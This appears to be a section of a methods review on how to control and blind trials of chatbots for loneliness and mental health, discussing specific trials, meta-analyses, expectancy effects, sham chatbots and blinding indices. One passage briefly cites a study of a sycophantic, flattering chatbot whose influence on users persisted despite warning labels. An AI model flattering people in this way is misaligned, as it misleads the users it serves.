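In the second trial, reported in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester students in Canada spent two weeks texting a fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes Sam as a caring friend designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

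The journal is a light control. Students with Sam exchanged eight to ten messages a day, so they had more interaction, novelty and sympathy than students writing one sentence. These advantages should have favored Sam, so its failure to beat the journal on loneliness is more informative. Sam did relieve negative mood more than journaling did, so a trial that measured only mood after each session would have counted it as a success. Measuring only loneliness would have missed that relief.

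The advantage of the human partner is harder to interpret. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs met briefly in the lab before they started texting, and that a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can suggest a study group or say hello in the corridor. So the result is good evidence for pairing up new students, but weaker evidence that words from a person comfort people more than the same words from a chatbot. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did. The researchers suspect that people also need the chance to give support, and students gave Sam much less of it.

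The trial may also have underestimated what a chatbot can do. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. With about 99 students in each group, chance could move the difference between the Sam and journal groups by about 0.28 SD before any adjustment for baseline.

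The third trial, *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, Kubb and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 1,345 US adults to Zenny, a scripted wellness chatbot on WhatsApp, or to links to three free wellness websites. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns WhatsApp. After about a month, wellbeing had risen by 0.26 SD in the Zenny group and 0.24 SD in the website group.

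Foran and colleagues conclude that Zenny was as effective as the websites. The arms differed by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval about −2.9 to 3.2 points, or −0.13 to 0.15 SD). This interval rules out a large advantage for either arm if the 58% of participants who never answered the final survey would have changed in similar ways.

But "as effective as" could also mean that neither had any effect. Participants started with an average wellbeing score of about 43 out of 100, and many had probably clicked on a wellness advert when they felt worse than usual. Regression to the mean and the bias in first answers could account for some or all of a rise of 0.25 SD in both arms. Foran and colleagues call for comparisons with people who receive no intervention.

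Low use makes the tie even less informative. Only 375 of the 949 people assigned to Zenny engaged with it in the first month, and those who chatted did so on about four days. If Zenny had raised the wellbeing of those 375 people by 0.30 SD more than the websites did, the average difference across the whole arm would be only 0.12 SD, which is within the confidence interval. The trial tested an offer that most people declined, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a chatbot that people use.

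### Pooled results by type of control

If stronger controls remove more of the unwanted influences, chatbots should look more effective against a waitlist than against an active control. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, found the opposite for depression across ten trials with 1,301 people.

| Control | Trials | People | Effect on depression (SD) |
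|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or electronic books | 5 | 312 | −0.53 |
| Waitlist | 3 | 814 | −0.19 |
| Usual care | 2 | 175 | Not significant |

The trials with self-help books differed from the others in ways that could explain their larger effects, so they don't show that a book is worse than nothing. They were small, averaging 62 people, compared with 271 for the waitlist trials. With 62 people, a difference has to be at least about 0.50 SD to be statistically significant. If researchers and journals are less likely to publish small trials that find nothing, the published ones will tend to show effects of about that size or larger, whatever the control. Most of the book trials also involved students or other young people, who may respond differently from the postnatal patients and office workers in the trials with usual care. If participants didn't open the book, it was also no stronger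 a control than a waitlist.

A larger review, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), pooled 29 trials and found no statistically significant difference between types of control. The effect on depression was −0.60 SD against active controls and −0.49 SD against passive ones. The active controls included other therapies, placebo activities and usual treatment, which may amount to very little. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

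These reviews also differ in the comparisons they allow. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excluded any trial whose control group used a chatbot. Its average effect of 0.30 SD therefore leaves out the closest comparisons, such as chatting with a bot about hobbies. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59 SD.

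Trials with different controls usually also differ in length, participants and chatbots, so a meta-analysis cannot reliably separate the effect of the control from the effects of those other differences. To find out how much the choice of control matters, researchers need to randomly assign people to different controls within one trial.

### When the control helps too

The main argument against active controls is that they may improve wellbeing too, whether participants keep a journal, read a good self-help site or talk about a hobby. If a chatbot helps just as much, the trial will find no difference, and a careless reader will conclude that the chatbot is useless. A company that wants a large effect therefore has reason to prefer a waitlist, and a critic who wants to find no effect can choose an active control that improves wellbeing.

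One answer is to use a control that earlier trials have shown to be beneficial. If the control is a website that improves wellbeing, a chatbot that matches it must also help, provided the website still works in the new trial. It may not, because the new participants may be healthier, less interested or unwilling to click on the links. Foran and colleagues chose their resources because they were evidence-based, but their trial could not check whether the resources helped its participants.

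A third, untreated arm provides that check. Suppose three trials measure loneliness from 0 to 10 and get these final averages, which are invented:

| Trial | No treatment | Journal | Chatbot | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | Both activities helped |
| B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Neither did anything |
| C | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | Both made things worse, perhaps by taking time from friends |

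If the trials compared only the journal and the chatbot, all three would find a difference of zero. The untreated arm distinguishes them, although trial A still can't show why the two activities helped. People in the journal and chatbot arms may have benefited from a daily routine or from hope, neither of which requires a chatbot.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a three-week pilot with 147 adults. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that delivers brief therapy focused on finding solutions. A second had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third only answered the surveys.

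Compared with the survey-only group, depression on the main scale fell by 0.47 SD with ChatMind and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT. Comparing ChatMind only with ChatGPT would have made AI therapy look ineffective, while comparing it only with the survey-only group would have seemed to support ChatMind's particular method. Together, the three arms suggest that talking to a chatbot may have helped, but that ChatMind's therapy design added little that the trial could detect.

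This evidence is weak, however. General wellbeing, anxiety and scores on a second depression scale did not improve significantly with either chatbot. The groups had only 44 and 60 people, so the trial could not rule out a difference of nearly 0.4 SD between ChatMind and ChatGPT in either direction. People in the ChatMind group were also less likely to complete all their sessions (39%, compared with 62% for ChatGPT), so ChatMind could be the better therapy and still have produced similar results because people used it less.

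The untreated arm also had the weaknesses of a waitlist. Its members knew that others were using a chatbot, and their only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind after three weeks. Kuta and colleagues also told them not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the wait. This kept the control arm untreated, but anyone who already confided in ChatGPT had to stop, as in a deactivation trial. If losing that outlet made them feel worse, both chatbots would look more effective than they were.

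A third, untreated arm can be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between a chatbot and an active control, researchers need about 1,570 people in each of those arms. If they expect the chatbot to beat no treatment by 0.30 SD, fewer than 100 untreated people are enough to detect that difference, because it is larger and the chatbot arm is already so big. If the true advantage over no treatment is only 0.10 SD, the untreated arm would also need about 1,570 people.

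Researchers who want to claim that a chatbot is as good as an active control should decide in advance how much worse it could be and still count as equivalent. If they choose 0.10 SD, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie above −0.10. Foran and colleagues' interval goes down to −0.13, so their trial would narrowly miss that standard, even though the two averages were almost identical.

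The same reasoning applies to trials that take AI away. Zhao and colleagues gave their control arm a one-day ban, but a closer match would be to block something else, such as online games, for the full two weeks, with the same software and the same pay.

A control group asked to give up games instead of ChatGPT could also benefit. Someone who gives up their evening games may see more of their friends, and the trial would then find little difference between the groups even if giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness. A company could cite that result as proof that its assistant does no harm. A third group that kept both games and ChatGPT would show whether giving up either one made a difference.

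## Expectations and the limits of blinding

Two groups can spend the same twenty minutes a day on similar activities and still expect different benefits. A student who receives a companion app may hope to feel less lonely by the end of term, while one who receives word games probably has no such hope. If that hope itself reduces loneliness, the app will appear to work better than the games even if its conversations have no effect.

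Unlike a demand effect, an expectancy effect can change how a student feels and not only what she reports, so an anonymous survey doesn't remove it. Researchers have to make both groups equally hopeful, usually by blinding them, which means keeping them from knowing which treatment they have.

Druart and colleagues also distinguish a placebo response from a placebo effect. A placebo response is any change that follows an inactive treatment, including recovery that would have happened anyway. The placebo effect is only the part of that change that comes from expectation or similar psychological mechanisms. If people with a fake chatbot improve by 0.30 SD, expectation may therefore have contributed much less than 0.30 SD.

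### What a trial can hide

Drug researchers can give everyone identical pills. Researchers who study AI can hide some facts about the treatment and not others.

| Fact | Can researchers hide it? | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis | Often, with a general description of the study | Repeated questions about loneliness |
| The model version | Yes, behind the same chat window | Speed, style, or the model naming itself |
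| The prompt or a single feature | Usually | A user notices that the chatbot forgets her name |
| The participant's arm, from an interviewer or analyst | Yes | The participant mentions the app |
| That one is talking to an AI | Only by deceiving people | Instant, fluent replies at 3 a.m. |
| That one has lost access to an AI | No | The blocked website |

Anthropic hid the model version in Project Deal, so participants' beliefs about the two models can't explain their ratings. Hiding the trial arm from an interviewer reduces bias less in a wellbeing trial than in a medical one. When the outcome is a questionnaire about loneliness, participants assess themselves, and they know whether they have been using a chatbot.

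### Why an active control may not be enough

In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), Walter Boot, Daniel Simons and two colleagues argue that most psychological trials have a basic design flaw. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trial shows that a treatment caused an improvement only if the control group accounts for the other possible causes, including expectation.
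2. An active control accounts for expectation only if both groups expect the same improvement on each outcome.
3. Researchers almost never check whether they do.
4. Many claims that a psychological treatment works are therefore premature.

Expectations need to be compared on each outcome, because two groups can be equally busy and still expect different improvements. Someone who trains her memory for ten hours will expect to do better on memory tests, but someone who does crosswords for ten hours may not.

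Earlier trials had found that action video games improved performance on some tests of attention and perception more than slower games did. University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes two follow-up surveys by Boot's team, each of 200 people. Participants watched a clip of either an action game or a slower one such as Tetris, saw the tests, and said whether playing that game would improve their scores. They expected the action game to help more on exactly the tests where the trials had found a larger benefit.

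The first premise is safe only if expectations can change the outcome in question, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Expectation effects in working memory training*, Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022) tried to make expectations as different as possible. They gave about 125 people several sessions of either memory training or a trivia game. They led half to expect improvement and half to expect the opposite, both by what they told them and by rigging tests to make them feel they were getting better or worse. The second group ended up neutral instead of pessimistic. Afterwards, the group led to expect improvement scored higher on a set of ten cognitive measures, whichever activity they had done.

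The published p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers had predicted. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.09, so a gap in expectations of nearly one SD produced a borderline result.

Shorter experiments have been less favourable to Boot's argument. A 2019 study by Tiraboschi and colleagues found that a few sentences about the benefits of gaming improved scores on a test of visual attention. Joessel and colleagues repeated it in 2025 with a larger sample and better blinding, and found no effect. *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention* (2026), by Gonçalves and three co-authors, including Tiraboschi, tested the idea again with 140 people, a persuasive video and a ten-minute shooting game. The video raised expectations in one of the two comparisons but didn't improve attention scores in either.

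Expectations may affect wellbeing more easily than they affect attention. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* describes an "illusory placebo effect", in which people believe they have improved as much as they expected to, while their test scores show no such gain. Researchers running a memory training trial can detect this by comparing beliefs with scores, but a loneliness trial has no equivalent test, and someone who believes she is less lonely may well be less lonely. Null results for expectation effects on attention are therefore only weak evidence that expectations don't affect mood.

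The second premise is sound as a rule for proof, but unequal expectations don't show that a treatment failed. People often expect a treatment to work because it does. Most of us would correctly predict that aspirin relieves headaches better than a vitamin pill. The surveys would match the game trials if expectation caused the gains, but they would also match if people could tell which game exercises attention.

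Active controls can also match the treatment in the benefits people expect. Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, ran a similar survey about walking programmes, which researchers usually compare with stretching. People generally expected the same mental benefits from both, so expectation is a poor explanation for the advantage of walking.

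The third premise has good support in brain training research, where it began. In *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, Masurovsky (2020) reviewed 19 trials in healthy older adults, all published after Boot's paper. Only four measured expectations, and ten had no active control. No one has yet done the same count for trials of AI chatbots, though Druart and colleagues' planned review will record how each trial handled blinding and expectancy.

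So the conclusion holds for trials that rely on self-reported wellbeing without checking expectations, which is probably most of them. "Premature" is the right word because such trials leave the question open. How much this omission matters depends on how much expectations differ between groups and how strongly they affect mood.

### An app that did nothing

Researchers have tried to raise expectations deliberately. Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021), in *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies*, gave 132 students in Basel a phone programme they designed to be useless. Students watched a two-minute video daily for 20 days that showed a plain green picture or supposedly played a tone too soft to hear.

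Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first was told that green light and soft tones calm a brain region involved in stress. The second took selfies before and after the video on certain days, and the app displayed results indicating improved mood in their faces, which the researchers had written in advance. The third group got both the explanation and the feedback, and the fourth got neither.

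The students rated how much they expected the programme to help, on a scale from 3 to 27. The typical rating fell in every group, from 12 to 7 with the theory alone, from 11 to 6 with the feedback alone, from 11.5 to 7.5 with both, and from 10 to 8.5 with neither. The group that received neither ended with the highest expectations, perhaps because those students had been promised nothing and so were not disappointed.

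The trial's published results cover only expectations, not mood or stress, so they can't show a digital placebo effect (an improvement caused by belief in an app), though the trial is sometimes taken as evidence for one. The results do suggest that a paragraph of scientific explanation can't keep people hopeful about a dull product. The data date from 2015, and a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences may sustain people's expectations much better than a green screen.

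### The same chatbot with three reputations

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), by Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, comes closer to current products. Before 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot, the researchers told each person that it cared about them, that it had no motives, or that it would try to manipulate them. About half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Both chatbots were the same regardless of what people had been told.

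| Rating from 1 to 7 | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3 gives effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA is empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

Trust in GPT-3 differed by 0.79 SD between participants given a one-sentence description of it as caring and those given one of it as manipulative. The descriptions did not significantly change any of these ratings of ELIZA. This is some evidence against a pure demand effect, since participants who only wanted to repeat what the researchers had told them could have praised ELIZA too. More likely, a description affects how people interpret a conversation only if the conversation makes enough sense to be read in several ways.

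People were also less likely to believe a negative description of the chatbot than a positive one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative.

The researchers describe a feedback loop in which people who think the AI cares write more warmly, and the AI replies in kind. This would matter a great deal for blinding, because participants' beliefs would change the treatment itself. But this analysis grouped people by what they ended up believing, not by what they had been told. Someone might decide that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation went badly, which would produce the same pattern with the causation reversed. The clearest trend was also the negative one, and the messages of people who thought GPT-3 was caring did not become significantly warmer as the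 conversation went on.

The outcomes were ratings of the product after one conversation of about half an hour. Nobody measured whether the caring description made people less lonely or distressed. GPT-3 is also much less capable than the models people now confide in.

### Newer experiments

Recent studies confirm that descriptions change what people think of an AI, but they don't confirm that descriptions change much else. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three creative tasks with one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A web page described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Before starting, people who had read the inflated description rated their model's intelligence 0.66 SD higher than people who had read the deflated one. The gap narrowed with use but remained. The quality of the work depended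 on the actual model, not the description.

(The account of the procedure places the first ratings before the web page, in which case the page couldn't have influenced them. The results treat them as a reaction to it. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the account of the procedure is probably a slip.)

The change in people's opinions during the session depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. It was unrelated to how well they had done. Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on user ratings should hide the model's identity or measure expectations and adjust for them. This applies to satisfaction surveys about AI products, where users normally know the brand.

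In other cases, raised expectations fade once people use the system. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In two of three rounds, the students believed that AI was assisting the mouse. They expected to do much better in those rounds, rating their expected performance at about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the plain mouse. Their speed, errors, and ratings of effort and usability did not reliably differ between rounds. Yet in interviews, several described the first supposed AI mouse as smoother or faster, so testimonials alone would have suggested that the AI worked.

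Two further studies show that beliefs about an AI can be hard to change, or can change without altering the AI's effect on people. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), researchers tried to make 46 people see an AI as having or lacking a mind, but found no significant difference between the two groups' beliefs afterwards. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed people's view of a flattering chatbot but not its effect on them.

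None of these experiments is a true replication of the 2023 study. A replication would need a current model, the same three descriptions and a measure of wellbeing. These experiments lasted one session or measured reactions to a product. It is still unknown whether a hopeful description makes people less lonely after a month with a modern chatbot, though a trial to find out would cost little.

### Sham chatbots

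A sham chatbot looks like the real one but lacks the ingredient under test, and is meant to make the control group expect the same benefit. Researchers have to decide what that ingredient is before building one. Masurovsky describes a brain-training game designed to teach multitasking, for which the developers also made a nearly identical version with one task at a time. A therapy chatbot could similarly keep its name, greeting and daily reminders but lose its therapeutic exercises. The hobby chat in the UK advice trial was close to this, although participants could tell from the topic that they were not getting help with their problems.

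Companion chatbots are harder to imitate. If they help by giving warm attention, users will notice that a sham without it is cold. Users gave ELIZA only about 2 out of 7 for trust, even when the researchers had described it as caring. A trial that compared a modern companion with ELIZA would therefore compare a hopeful group with an annoyed one, which might be worse than using a waitlist. A convincing sham may itself comfort people, in which case the trial will underestimate the real chatbot's effect.

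Ethical concerns also limit the use of shams. People who volunteer for a trial of a mental health chatbot may be in serious difficulty, and someone who believes she is already getting treatment may put off seeing a doctor. Druart and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. A sham therefore has to detect a crisis and direct people to help as reliably as the real product, even if this makes it a less inert control.

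Consent is easier to obtain if researchers tell everyone that they may receive a version without the part being tested, and explain afterwards which one they had. This lowers hope equally in both arms. Stalujanis and colleagues deceived participants outright and told them so through the app on the last day, which may be acceptable for healthy students and a green screen. Falsely telling a depressed person that software had detected an improvement in her face would be much harder to justify.

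Druart and colleagues regard the choice of control as an ethical matter as well as a scientific one. A sham withholds possible help from a few hundred people for some weeks, but a badly controlled trial can lead millions of people to rely on a product that does nothing.

### Measuring hope

Researchers can also ask people what they expect. The Credibility and Expectancy Questionnaire, which Stalujanis and colleagues used, has six questions, some about how logical the treatment seems and others about how much improvement the person expects. In an AI trial, researchers should ask about each outcome separately, because people might expect a companion app to relieve loneliness but a journal to improve their mood.

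It is hard to choose when to ask participants about their expectations. Before the trial starts, they are rating a description. In Basel, the typical credibility score dropped from 16 to 13 after a single session, so ratings from before that session would have overstated how convincing the programme was. After a few weeks, participants are partly reporting what the treatment has already done for them. The best time to ask is probably just after a short first try. Boot's team suggests a safer method of showing both treatments to a separate group and adjusting the treatments until people expect equal benefit from each.

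Groups can differ in their expectations even when a trial finds no significant difference. With 50 people in each arm, the gap could be nearly 0.4 SD without reaching statistical significance. If each SD of expectation improved mood by 0.25 SD (an invented figure), that gap would produce a 0.10 SD difference in mood, as large as the whole effect on loneliness in the deactivation trial. Questionnaires may also miss part of what people expect. Parong and colleagues point out that placebos can relieve pain even in people who report no expectation of relief.

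### Did participants guess?

If a trial has a sham, researchers can ask participants at the end which version they think they had. The Bang blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, turns the answers from one arm into a single number:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone asked, including those who are unsure

If 80 of 100 people with the real chatbot guess right, 10 guess wrong and 10 are unsure, the index is (80 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.57 to 0.83. A value of 1 means everybody guessed right, 0 is what random guessing would produce, and −1 means everybody guessed wrong.

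An index of 0.70 looks like a failure of blinding, but its meaning depends on the other arm. Here are two possible sham groups to set beside it:

| Arm | Think they had the real chatbot | Think they had the sham | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Sham, first case | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Sham, second case | 70 | 20 | 10 | −0.50 |

In the first case, participants worked out which chatbot they had, so 80% of those with the real chatbot believe they had it, compared with 10% of those with the sham. In the second, nearly everyone in both arms believes they had the real chatbot, so expectations are almost equal, as the sham was meant to ensure. Researchers who report one figure for the whole trial would hide the difference between these two cases.

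As with guesses about a study's aim, people can guess their group correctly because they really benefited. Suppose the sham is a perfect imitation, and people guess purely by how they feel. Of 100 people with the real chatbot, 60 improve and guess that they had the real one, while the other 40 guess that they didn't. Of 100 people with the sham, 30 improve anyway and guess wrong, and 70 guess right. The indices are 0.20 for the real chatbot and 0.40 for the sham. Both make it look as if some people spotted a flaw in the sham, even though nobody did.

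Correcting for participants' guesses would hide the chatbot's effect. In both arms, everyone who thought they had the real chatbot improved, and nobody who thought they had the sham did. An analyst who compared only people with the same belief would therefore find no effect, although the chatbot had doubled the number of people who got better. It helps to ask participants for their guess in the first days, before much benefit is likely, and to ask for the reason. "It kept repeating itself" is evidence of a poor sham, while "I've been sleeping better" may be evidence of a good treatment.

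None of this is possible in a deactivation trial, because everyone would know which group they were in. Researchers can still ask people beforehand what they think a fortnight without AI will do to them. If participants hope for a healthy detox, AI would look more harmful than it is, and if they dread the ban, it would look more valuable. Harm caused by negative expectations is called a nocebo effect, and *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* argues that generative AI could strengthen both placebo and nocebo effects.

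### Does improvement from belief count?

Some researchers want to use expectation effects instead of removing them. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* reviews the case for doing this in digital mental health. It reports that expectations predict improvement about as strongly online as in face-to-face care, and recommends shaping them at every stage, for example through recruitment messages, a warm and competent tone, and stories of other people who benefited.

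Even if people's expectations predict their recovery, they may not cause it. People who expect to recover may have milder problems, or may know from experience that they usually recover. But if a truthful, encouraging introduction does make people feel better, it is hard to see why a clinic should withhold it.

Simons disagrees in the University of Illinois article. He accepts that placebo effects can help people, but does not want schools to change their curricula, or older people to buy brain-training games, on the basis of expectation effects alone. Masurovsky adds that an ineffective game takes up time people could spend exercising or with friends.

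The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Improvement from belief should count when a college decides whether to offer a chatbot. Students will know the chatbot's reputation when they use it, so the college should compare its overall effect with that of the alternatives, including the hope each one inspires. A trial that artificially equalised expectations would give the college the wrong answer. But improvement from belief should not count as evidence for a claim about mechanism, such as that the chatbot's therapy exercises relieve depression or that its memory makes people feel understood.

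For the college's decision, the hope has to come from an honest description, since a benefit that depends on a false promise can't justify the promise. The college also has to describe the chatbot to its students much as the researchers described it to participants. Recruitment alone can change the result. Masurovsky discusses an experiment in which people who answered an advert for "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement" did better on tests after training than people who answered a neutral one, although the two groups performed equally well in the training. The advert may have raised hopes, or attracted people who already had them.

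When only people who believe in an exercise are motivated to do it, the effect of their belief is hard to separate from the effect of the exercise. Masurovsky leaves open whether this motivation counts as a placebo effect. It seems more useful to treat it as part of how the exercise works, and to report how many people in each arm did the exercise.

### When the excitement passes

A college that pays for an improvement caused by belief also needs that improvement to last. The best evidence comes from Parong and colleagues, who retested their participants after explaining the deception. The advantage of the group led to expect improvement was no longer statistically significant, while the advantage of memory training over trivia was. This fits the idea that skills outlast the effects of belief, but the first expectancy effect was so uncertain that its later loss of significance is weak evidence.

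Hope can also fade without any explanation from researchers, as it did in Basel, though habits or friendships that it prompted may last.

To test whether the benefit of high expectations lasts, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign them to read either a modest or an enthusiastic description of it, both true. If the group that read the enthusiastic description has higher wellbeing after two weeks but not after six months, the extra benefit depended on the excitement. Such a trial would need more than 3,000 people still answering surveys at six months to detect a difference of 0.10 SD.

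Public opinion could also bias whole trials by changing what participants expect. People who join when the press is praising chatbots are more hopeful than people who join after a scandal. Two trials of the same product, run three years apart, could therefore reach different results, and the later one might even find harm after the earlier one found benefit. If trials asked participants a few questions about their expectations at baseline, readers could see whether this had happened.
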